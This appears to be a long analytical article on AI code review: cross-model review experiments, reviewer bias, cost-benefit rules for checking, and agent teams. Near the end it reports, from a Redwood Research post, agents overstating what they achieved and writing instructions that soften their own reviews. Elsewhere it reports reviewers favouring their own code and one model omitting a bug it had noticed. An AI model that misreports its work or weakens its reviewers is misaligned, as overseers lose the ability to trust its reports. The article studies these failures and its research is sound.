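| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.382 | 118.0 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.443 | 112.4 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.389 | 135.8 s |
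| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.312 | 67.9 s |

Claude's review raised Codex's pass rate by 18.1 percentage points, and Codex's review of its own work raised it by 12.9 points. Codex's review lowered Claude's pass rate by 8.6 points because it fixed three failures but broke 13 correct solutions. Claude's review of its own work fixed three failures and broke three correct solutions, which left its pass rate unchanged and added 72% to the cost.

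Both gains and the loss remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the loss only barely did (p = 0.046). The difference between the two mixed pairings, 89.7% against 82.8%, could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

In one of the cases that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Codex's draft failed because it contained formatting marks that the grader couldn't parse, and Claude removed them. If many of Codex's 33 failures were like this, part of the 18-point gain came from fixing formatting rather than finding bugs.

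### Could skill alone explain it?

The final pass rate depended mostly on which model did the review. Programs that Claude reviewed passed 90% to 91% of the time, whichever model wrote the draft, and programs that Codex reviewed passed 83% to 85%. In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the pairings to human code review. In this comparison, a principal engineer can usefully check a junior colleague's work, but it may be a mistake to let the junior rewrite the principal's.

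Claude's drafts also left a reviewer little to fix, since only 10 of the 116 failed. The reviewer had about ten times as many correct drafts to break as failed drafts to fix. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it fixed 79% of the failures and broke 6.0% of the correct drafts. At those rates, a reviewer of Claude's drafts would fix about eight and break about six, a net gain of one or two tasks.

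The reviewers' handling of correct drafts looks more like distrust, because each was roughly twice as likely to break a correct program if the other model had written it. Codex broke 12.3% of Claude's correct drafts and 7.2% of its own, while Claude broke 6.0% of Codex's and 2.8% of its own.

The counts are small, though, and Codex may have broken more of Claude's correct drafts because some of them solved problems that Codex couldn't. Suppose Claude solved all 83 problems that Codex solved, plus 23 more. If Codex broke six of the 83, as it did when reviewing its own drafts, the other seven it broke were among the 23 it had failed alone. A reviewer that can't solve a problem may well mistake a correct solution for a wrong one. This doesn't explain Claude's gap, since the problems Codex solved were probably the easier ones, but that gap is only two or three drafts.

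### Did the reviewers know whose code it was?

The prompt called each draft a "submitted solution" and didn't say which model wrote it. Bias against a model's name can't have caused the result, though a reaction to the other model's style could have.

Models seem poor at recognising their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to look at one solution at a time and say whether they had written it. The models scored between 49% and 58% on a measure where always answering "no" scores 50%. When they had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to claim the longer one. But a trained classifier could tell most of the code's authors apart, so the code does carry stylistic traces.

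Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, come closer to testing bias with correctness held fixed. They collected 109 pairs of implementations from each of ten recent coding models. Each pair had one wrong and one correct attempt at the same request. All ten models then reviewed all the code without knowing which model wrote it, and this time they could write and run tests.

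The three GPT reviewers (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) were much harder on other models' code than on their own:

| | Reviewer's own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code rejected | 14% to 34% | 45% to 61% |
| Wrong code accepted | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |

A difference in error rates can't explain the first row, because all of that code was correct. This is better evidence of bias than anything in the Claude and Codex experiment, but it doesn't establish family bias, because the "other models" include the other two GPT models. Each model's pairs also came from requests that it had got wrong at least once, so the two columns cover different requests. And a model's preference for code that matches its own reading of a request could again be mistaken for self-preference.

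The Claude reviewers mostly had the opposite fault of accepting wrong code. The four Claude models rejected only 1% to 8% of correct code, but they accepted 77% to 95% of wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 also favoured its own work, accepting 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. These results are hard to reconcile with the complaint that Claude is too critical of other models' work, although they measure only verdicts and don't show how much testing went into each one.

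Strictness didn't make the GPT reviewers more accurate either. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong code and 58% of the correct code, so its rejections barely helped distinguish one from the other. The reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment did far better, probably because contest problems are short and fully specified. Cuadron and Gupta's wrong implementations came from larger projects and contained mistakes that the writer had missed before submitting its work.

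### Correcting a draft or solving the task again

When Claude turns a failing Codex draft into a working program, it may have corrected the draft, or it may have ignored the draft and solved the problem itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separate the two with four conditions:

1. A weaker model answers alone.
2. A stronger model reviews the weaker model's draft and improves it.
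3. The stronger model answers alone, without seeing a draft.
4. The stronger model gets the same review instructions as in condition 2, but the draft is empty, for example a function that does nothing.

If A1 to A4 are the accuracies in these conditions, the gain from review, A2 − A1, is the sum of three effects:

re-solving = A3 − A1

scaffold = A4 − A3

content = A2 − A4

Re-solving is what the stronger model achieves by answering the question itself. The scaffold effect comes from asking for a review and supplying a template, even an empty one. The content effect is the value of what the weaker model wrote, and it is negative if the draft misleads the reviewer.

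Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of small models. The results for GPT-4o-mini as the writer and Gemini Flash as the reviewer show the pattern most clearly:

| Condition | Graduate science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.3% | 28.5% |
| 2. Gemini Flash reviews the draft | 87.4% | 78.1% |
| 3. Gemini Flash alone | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| 4. Gemini Flash reviews an empty draft | 90.4% | 86.0% |

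On the multiple-choice science questions, the 54-point gain after review came entirely from Gemini re-solving the questions. Gemini did slightly better without the draft, though the difference (a content effect of −3.0 points) could be chance.

On programming, by contrast, Gemini did much better when it reviewed a draft than when it wrote a program from nothing, but an empty template helped more than a real draft. The scaffold effect was 42.9 points and the content effect −7.9. Ning and colleagues suggest that an empty template prompts the model to complete and tidy a working program, while a weak draft leads it to keep a bad structure. Because the template contained no solution, the size of the scaffold effect also suggests that many of Gemini's unaided programs failed on something like input handling rather than on the algorithm.

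With the roles swapped, the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, reviewed the work of the stronger one, Gemini. Its revisions cut Gemini's accuracy on the science questions from 89.9% to 57.6%. Codex's revisions also made Claude's results worse, but by much less. On the programming problems, however, GPT-4o-mini raised Gemini's pass rate from 43.7% to 51.6%. A weaker reviewer can therefore help when the writer's drafts often fail, as more than half of Gemini's did.

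Xiang and colleagues' experiment has no empty-draft condition, but it has the first three conditions, which are enough to isolate the re-solving effect. Claude alone scored 19.8 points higher than Codex alone and 1.7 points higher than Claude reviewing Codex. Starting from Codex's drafts therefore gave Claude no measurable improvement over working alone.

Codex scored 11.2 points higher when it reviewed Claude's drafts than when it worked alone. But it gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, so most of the 11.2-point gain may have come from having a second attempt. Codex seems to have benefited surprisingly little from Claude's drafts, even though they were right nine times out of ten.

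Routing a task straight to the stronger model is better when that model is clearly stronger at that kind of task and doesn't need the draft. This is often true of knowledge questions. It was also true of Xiang and colleagues' programming problems, where Claude alone passed more often than Codex followed by Claude, at about half the cost. But in Ning and colleagues' other pair, GPT-5 mini scored 79.3% on the science questions when it revised a weaker model's answers and 76.3% alone. On programming, GPT-5 mini did best with an empty draft, as Gemini had. A user who routes code to a stronger model may therefore get better results by giving it a template and a request to check it, without the weaker model's attempt.

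Routing also depends on the user knowing which model is stronger. Suzhen Zhong, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, warns in the LeadDev article that a model good at isolated problems may struggle with an organisation's own architecture and conventions. In that case, a draft may contain decisions or project knowledge that a fresh attempt would lose.

### Greptile's test on real pull requests

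Both experiments score the final answer, so a reviewer gets no credit for noticing a bug that it fails to fix. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) measured whether reviewers notice bugs. Caridad works at Greptile, which sells AI code review and has since built a feature called Model Inversion that has each pull request reviewed by a model from a different company than the model that wrote it. Greptile therefore has a commercial interest in showing that a second model family finds more bugs. It also built its review agent with Anthropic's software, according to Anthropic's *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK*.

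Caridad collected 500 pull requests written by Claude Code and 500 written by Codex, and ran each product's review command three times on each pull request. The answer key was roughly 1,500 comments about verified bugs, which Caridad identified from developers' reactions, votes and the later history of the code. An AI judge matched the reviewers' comments to the key.

The reviewers found between 50.5% and 62.0% of the high-severity bugs, depending on the pairing. GPT-5.5 found more of them than Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude's code, and Opus found more than GPT-5.5 in Codex's code. Caridad gives no confidence intervals. The measure doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer could raise its score by commenting on everything.

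Caridad's explanation is that each model tends to miss the kinds of bug it tends to write. Wrong data or missing behaviour made up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's code and 24.2% of those in Codex's. GPT was better than Opus at finding them (69.0% against 63.3%). Opus was better at finding mistakes about what the code was meant to do, which were more common in Codex's work.

This explains only a small part of the gap. Multiplying Caridad's share for each kind of bug by each reviewer's success rate gives GPT a lead of about half a point on Claude's code and Opus a similar lead on Codex's, but the measured leads were at least 2 points. If those leads are real, most of each must come from differences within each kind of bug. That fits the idea of shared blind spots but doesn't show what they are.

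The two models also reviewed very differently. Codex typically left one or two comments per review, while Opus left seven or eight, some of them praise or remarks about future risks. But 82.5% of the material Codex gathered came from searching the codebase for evidence, compared with 31.2% for Opus, which got most of its material from reading the change itself. Codex therefore spent more of its effort on checking, and ranking the two by number of comments would have reversed their order.

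GPT's instructions had a lot to do with how few problems it reported. In one review, GPT identified a deadlock (two processes each waiting for the other) in its reasoning but left it out of the finished review. Its recall was very low until Caridad asked for seven to ten comments. OpenAI describes a trade-off in its Codex reviewers between catching real bugs and raising false alarms. It can shift the balance with instructions that range from reporting only critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible. Different instructions may also explain why the GPT models reported few problems here but rejected about half of all correct code in Cuadron and Gupta's test, where they had to accept or reject.

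### What distrust buys when the reviewer can rewrite

In Greptile's test, GPT-5.5 found more of the bugs in Claude's code than Claude did, but in Xiang and colleagues' experiment it made Claude's code worse. These results are compatible because a mistaken comment did no harm in Greptile's test, while a mistaken correction in the experiment replaced a working program. A reviewer can be good at finding bugs that another model family missed and still break working code if all its corrections are applied without a check.

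The benefit of a second model family may also be smaller than it looks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and talk scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it came from a different family.

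Song also found 136 false alarms, out of the outside reviewers' 1,995, in which the reviewer seems to have objected that a tool or feature associated with the writer's model didn't exist. (Song sorted the alarms by keyword and didn't check the sorting by hand.) The reviewer was apparently just unfamiliar with the tool or feature, though the objection could easily pass for contempt. Such an objection wastes a minute of someone's time if it is only a comment, but a reviewer with write access might delete a working feature.

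Asking a reviewer for a fix can make it more likely to reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that older models rejected many more correct programs when they had to explain each rejection and supply corrected code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. After Farrag corrected the mislabelled programs in the benchmarks, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix.

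When a reviewer in Farrag's study correctly rejected a buggy program, the reviewer's fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, asking for explanations and fixes produces about nine working repairs and two extra false alarms. The repairs are worth the extra false alarms if someone tests each fix before accepting it. Some of the edits to correct programs broke them, and a pipeline like Xiang and colleagues' would have let those edits through.

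In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read by hand, Codex replaced one of Claude's working solutions with a completely different design that failed, and deleted a check that protected an edge case in one of its own programs. Helpful reviewers more often kept the draft's structure and repaired one faulty part. This pattern is only an impression, because they didn't count how often each reviewer rewrote a draft. They suggest making the reviewer first decide whether to intervene, and only then write code.

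The cache bug shows how one omission from a brief can lead a reviewer to undo a correct fix. Suppose Fable fixes the bug by adding the customer company's number to the cache key, and Sol reviews the patch with permission to edit. If Fable's brief again leaves out that two companies can share user numbers, the company number looks redundant to Sol, which removes it. The tests still pass, but customers can see each other's data again. If Sol could only comment, it would ask why the company number was there, and Fable could explain.

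## What checking costs in agent teams, and when it pays

In the pairings that Xiang and colleagues tested, a single review added between 12 and 25 cents to the cost of a programming task. Agent teams can spend far more, because a lead agent may start several builders and then several testers. In one test on web applications, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and only one of four teams clearly did better. Nobody has worked out how much of the teams' cost came from checking. Whether a check is worth its price depends mainly on how often the work is wrong and how much an error costs.

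### Fifty web apps, alone and in teams

In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked alone and as the lead of a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Vals AI ran each of the eight set-ups once. A lead could have up to five subagents working at a time and was instructed to split the job into independent parts, delegate them, then integrate and verify the result. Browser agents tested each finished app by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of their tests that passed.

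| Model and effort | Score alone | Score in a team | Cost per app alone | Cost per app in a team | Time alone | Time in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 min | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 min | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 min | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 min | 174.1 min |

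Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). The other three differences, from −0.3 to +3.4 points, could be due to chance. A test on 50 apps could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the 95% interval on the difference for Opus at maximum effort runs from −1.4 to +8.3 points. Opus's team may have been somewhat better than Opus alone, but it cost about $98 more per app.

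Sol also improved without a team. Raising its effort from medium to maximum added 11.4 points for $3.60 per app, while the medium-effort team added 7.3 points for $1.85. Opus working alone at medium effort matched or beat every Sol setup for less than half the price of Sol's most expensive team.

Most of the extra money went on re-reading context. Every time a subagent calls the model, the software resends the subagent's whole context, including the specification and working notes. AI companies charge less for this cached text, but there was a lot of it. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and the lead read 17 million, compared with 55 million for Opus working alone. Builders re-read their context just as testers do, so even a team that never checked anything would have paid for much of this.

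The two leads also organised the work differently. Sol's lead divided the app among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a shared specification for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each starting after the previous one finished. This helps explain why Opus's teams took up to 2.3 times as long as Opus alone, while Sol's teams finished sooner than Sol alone. One of Opus's maximum-effort teams ran out of time while still verifying, after spending an estimated $189.

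Each team ran on one model, so Opus's testers were checking work by other copies of Opus. The testing may well have been excessive, but it can't have come from distrust of a rival's work. A user who sees Opus send testers to check GPT subagents therefore shouldn't assume that GPT is the reason. Both lead agents had also been told to verify, and Vals AI doesn't separate the cost of testing from the cost of building.

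### The break-even rule

Suppose a share q of the work is wrong, and each error costs L if nobody catches it. Without a check, the expected loss is qL per task. A reviewer fixes a share f of the errors, breaks a share b of the correct work, and costs c. With the check, the expected loss becomes

q(1 − f)L + (1 − q)bL + c

The check pays if this is less than qL, which simplifies to

L × [qf − (1 − q)b] > c

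The bracket is the share of tasks that the reviewer turns from wrong to right, minus the share it turns from right to wrong. If the bracket is positive, dividing c by it gives the break-even point, the smallest error cost at which the check is worthwhile. If the bracket is zero or negative, the check is never worthwhile.

Xiang and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (in Codex) reviewed and rewrote each other's programs, supplies every number except L:

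| Writer | Reviewer | q | f | b | Bracket | c | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 0.284 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.181 | $0.253 | $1.40 |
| Codex | Codex | 0.284 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.129 | $0.122 | $0.94 |
| Claude | Codex | 0.086 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.086 | $0.156 | none |
| Claude | Claude | 0.086 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | $0.163 | none |

Claude's review of Codex's drafts produced a net gain of 21 tasks out of 116, or 0.181 per task. Each review cost 25.3 cents, so each net fix cost $1.40 (0.253 ÷ 0.181), which matches the figure Xiang and colleagues report. The sample is small, and a standard calculation puts the true cost per net fix between about $0.95 and $2.70. Even $2.70 is low for professional software, since a developer paid $100 an hour earns that in about a minute and a half.

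When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, the net effect was 10 fewer tasks solved. Higher stakes make this review less worthwhile, because each broken program does more damage. If an error costs $100, the review loses about $8.60 per task, in addition to its own price.

Those losses came from regressions. If automated tests had rejected every edit that broke a working program, b would have been zero. With the same fixes and the same price, the bracket would then be 0.026, and Codex's review of Claude's work would pay for itself whenever an error cost more than about $6.

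The rule only compares checking with not checking, so a check can pass it even when another option is better. Claude alone cost 3.6 cents more per task than Codex alone and solved 23 more of the 116 problems. Switching from Codex to Claude is worthwhile once an error costs about 18 cents, a much lower threshold than for having Claude review Codex's work. The rule also treats all errors as equally costly, so it overstates the value of a reviewer that fixes trivial bugs and misses serious ones.

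It can also show how much checking a given failure rate justifies. In the cache example, Claude's check of a patch cost $1.80. Suppose such checks fix 80% of errors and break nothing. If Sol's patches fail 12% of the time, checking them pays when an error costs more than $18.75. If a Claude subagent's patches fail 6% of the time, the threshold is $37.50. If an error would cost $25, an impartial lead should therefore check every patch from Sol and none from the Claude subagent, though an observer would probably call this prejudice. A bug that exposes customers' data would cost far more than either threshold, so the lead should check every patch that could contain one.

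### When a wrong belief becomes waste

A lead agent doesn't know the true error rate, so it has to act on an estimate. Suppose it believes that a rival's patches fail 25% of the time when they really fail 5% of the time. A check costs 50 cents, fixes 80% of errors and breaks nothing, and an error costs $5. Then

apparent value = $5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = $1.00

real value = $5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = $0.20

The check seems to gain 50 cents, but it actually loses 30. Over 1,000 patches, the lead would waste $300.

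A bias in how a model scores its rivals wastes money only if it changes the decision to check. At these prices, a check pays when the error rate is above 12.5%, so a lead that mistook 5% for 10% would still not check the patches. If an error costs more than $12.50, the check is worthwhile even at the true rate of 5%. If it costs less than $2.50, the lead wouldn't check even at the rate it believes. The false belief wastes money only when an error costs between those two figures.

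The opposite mistake can cost more. Suppose the lead estimates that its own family's patches fail 5% of the time when they really fail 25% of the time. At $5 per error, it skips a 50-cent check worth $1.00, and so loses 50 cents per patch. As the cost of an error rises towards $12.50, the loss from the needless check shrinks to nothing, while the loss from the skipped check grows to $2.00. A needless check that breaks nothing loses at most its own price, but a skipped check can let through an error of any size. GPT-5's leniency towards its own family's broken code is therefore potentially more expensive than undue harshness towards other families' code.

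With the same numbers, if a rival's patches really do fail 25% of the time, one check is justified but a second is not. The first check fixes 80% of the failures, which leaves 5% of the patches wrong. A second check of the same quality would then be worth 20 cents and cost 50.

A second check by the same model will probably do worse than that, because the model has already missed these errors. At $5 per error, the choice of second reviewer hardly matters, since even a perfect one would add only 25 cents of value. At $20 per error, the second check pays for itself if it catches more than half of the remaining errors, which a reviewer from another model family might do and the same model might not.

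### Whether another family catches different errors

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two leaderboards. On the smaller one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and by about 7 on the larger one. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. All of these models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, a second opinion from another company's model may become less useful as models improve.

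Still, checking across families seems to beat checking within one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open-weight models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and then judge each other's answers as correct or incorrect. Their main measure is

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

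If a model is right 70% of the time, and 85% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. On average, gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

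Lu and colleagues suspect that some models gain little from checking their answers because they already did so while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for older Llama and Qwen models. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, so an extra self-check may add little. The gain is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the solver can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer, and each new attempt costs money.

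The advantage of using a second model family looks smaller when models review longer pieces of work. Song compared which planted errors different reviews found. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews caught, both caught 52% when Claude did both reviews, 46% when GPT-5.4 did one of them, and 37% when the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The last figure may be low partly because Flash found fewer errors. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been unrelated, their best pair of reviews should have found about 64% of the errors, but it found 56.7%. So each model was more likely than average to miss an error that the other had missed.

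Reviewers differ partly because of how people set them up. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six AI systems that looked for planted errors in astrophysics papers. The correlation between the errors any two systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean they caught exactly the same ones. Two systems with the same structured prompt correlated at 0.48, although one made single calls to a model and the other was an agent with tools. Giving the same model a different prompt may therefore provide some of the variety people hope to get from a second model family, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of prompt and family.

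Agents from different developers tend to find the same bugs when they search a whole program. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed in 20 open-source projects and had ten models search the older, unfixed code. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same code ten times and compared nine of those runs with what other models found. Another model found a bug 87% of the time when all nine runs had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. Much of this overlap probably reflects how easy each bug is to spot. Whatever the cause, a second reviewer from another company mostly confirms the easy bugs and misses most of the hard ones.

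### The time people spend on findings

So far, c has covered only the price of tokens. That suits Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where the reviewer rewrote the program and nobody read any comments. Most teams want a person to look at the reviewer's findings. This human check prevents many regressions but costs far more than the model's review.

Suppose Claude reviews a Codex patch for 25 cents and leaves four comments, and a developer who earns $60 an hour takes two minutes to verify each one. This adds $8, raising c to $8.25. If the review still fixes and breaks the same share of programs, the break-even point rises from $1.40 to about $46. If the developer judges the comments better, fewer bad edits will get through and the break-even point will fall somewhat. At these prices, verifying one needless comment costs $2, about eight times as much as the whole AI review.

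Developers do spend time on such comments. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Asked how they had responded to AI comments on the changes they reviewed, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid. Many reported problems that arose at least half the time:

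| Problem with AI review comments | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Missed some important issues | 54% |
| Too long or complex | 53% |
| Nitpicking | 42% |
| Too many comments | 39% |
| Inaccurate | 35% |
| Hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These developers complained most often about missed problems, so they didn't just want less checking. Most also thought that AI had made their reviewing better (78%) and faster (68%). But those who used it for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, probably because people with the most to review are the most likely to turn to AI. More than half had used several passes or agents on one change, or had seen others do so, and they rated this highly, though some interviewees said that the extra passes had found the same issues again.

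*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many comments people ignore. It examined 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on public Python projects. Nobody had marked 15,652 of them (29%) as resolved, and only 1,056 of those had received a reply. In a sample of the replies, the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. People were less likely to act on long and complex comments, and most likely to act on comments that contained a ready-made code change. The number of resolved comments can overstate how many people acted on, because a developer can close a discussion without changing anything.

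A correct finding isn't always worth reading. Paina and colleagues used a panel of AI judges, which they checked against human grading, and the panel judged that about 85% of the bugs agents reported were real. But the researchers estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two thirds of those real bugs unfixed for at least ten years. The agents tended to report mistakes in arithmetic or in unusual cases, while maintainers more often fixed features that didn't handle all the inputs they should. An unfixed bug may still matter, since maintainers may not know about it or have time for it, but L is probably close to zero for many of the bugs in this group.

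Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to high produced more findings but not better ones. The cost of searching the 20 projects rose from $678 to $1,185, and the search returned 1,610 more findings and recovered roughly 96 more of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At two minutes each, a person would need about 54 hours to read the extra findings. At $60 an hour, that would cost over $3,200, more than six times the extra model cost.

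People re-test AI-written code themselves, too. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, though these rankings don't measure how many extra minutes anyone spent. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up AI output on 44 tasks with labelled screen recordings. That share is out of date because today's models write much more code in a day.

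### Teams that check too little

Agents also skip checks that would have been well worth doing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how many patients to miss.

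The team of Mythos Preview agents built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. An agent noticed the problem in only about 27% of team runs. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Each programmer in a team looked after its own part, and often none took charge of the whole program, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility.

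The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers observed the testing and fixing rather than assigning them at random. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference between single agents and teams, and that share was not statistically significant.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. In several versions of the experiment, each programmer needed a reviewer's approval before its part counted as finished, and some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. These teams still did worse than single agents. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. In the break-even rule, the reviews of separate parts probably had a low f for the errors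 that mattered, because many of those errors appeared only when the assembled program ran.

In Vals AI's test, by contrast, a Claude lead told to verify sent out waves of testers. In the sepsis task, Claude managers told to divide up and assign the work led teams that often missed a fatal flaw. The comparison is loose because the Claude versions and tasks differed, but it suggests that an agent's role and instructions strongly affect how much it checks. Agents in both tests worked only with copies of their own model, so neither test can show whether Claude would have checked work by another model family more.

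People seem to be checking less as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked code reviews in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those that did. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate dropped below 30%. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level. Comments on other changes had fallen almost as far, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline. If people read less of the code, more depends on an AI reviewer's verdict.

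### Reviewers that believe the report

That verdict is often too favourable, according to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post draws mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to verify. The author found that agents often overstated what they had achieved. The author also found that a separate copy of the model, asked to review the work critically, gave a reasonable picture only in fairly simple cases.

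Several things went wrong in harder cases. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that led to much gentler reviews. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers missed cheating much more often without such instructions. Their scores could also be a poor measure of real progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

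This is personal experience rather than a controlled test, and the author expected the problem to shrink considerably within a year. Some people had told the author that Codex oversold its work less but was also less capable on loosely specified tasks. Still, counting checks would miss the kind of failure the post describes, because the reviews took place but the reviewers believed the report.

An overstated report can affect both q and f in the break-even rule. If a lead estimates the failure rate from its reviewers' verdicts, it will underestimate q and skip checks that would pay. The report also lowers f, because a persuaded reviewer fixes fewer failures. For the patches that really fail 25% of the time, at $5 per error and 50 cents per check, a reviewer that fixes 80% of the failures is worth $1.00 per check, but one that fixes only 30% is worth 37.5 cents, less than the check costs.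 A second review won't help much if the second reviewer reads the same report. Running the program can help, because the result doesn't depend on how well the agent described its work.

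## Prompts and working rules that reduce needless re-checking

Anthropic and OpenAI now advise users to drop or narrow some of the self-checking instructions they wrote for older models, because newer models check their work without being told. It is much less clear whether a prompt can make a lead agent judge work from another model family more fairly, and the practical evidence is anecdotal.

### What the developers' guides advise

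According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 verifies its work unprompted, so an instruction such as "use a subagent to verify" adds a second round of checks. Anthropic advises removing such instructions, along with requests to double-check an answer and any checking step built into the surrounding software. It reports that this saves tokens with no loss in quality, but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Migration guide* repeats the advice for people moving from older Opus models.

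Opus 5 also delegates more readily than earlier models, which makes small jobs slower and more expensive. Anthropic suggests telling it to delegate only large, independent tasks and not to use subagents to check its own work. Claude Code users can also limit how many subagents run at once and whether subagents can start their own. These limits hold even if the model doesn't follow the prompt, but they can block a needed check.

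Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends telling the model to check its work at set intervals during long runs, using new subagents that compare the work with the specification. Anthropic finds that these subagents tend to do better than a model criticising itself. Both guides can be right, since an early mistake in a long run has more time to spoil later work. But copying the Fable instruction into an Opus 5 prompt adds the kind of line that Anthropic tells Opus 5 users to delete.

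Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all its current models, still recommends asking for a final self-check, except with Opus 5. Its list of what changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 doesn't mention verification, so the exception may well apply to Opus 5.5 too. For Fable 5.2, the listed changes include subagent delegation and "caution that builds up", so prompts tuned for Fable 5 may need revising. Anthropic recommends testing any technique that names one model before using it on another.

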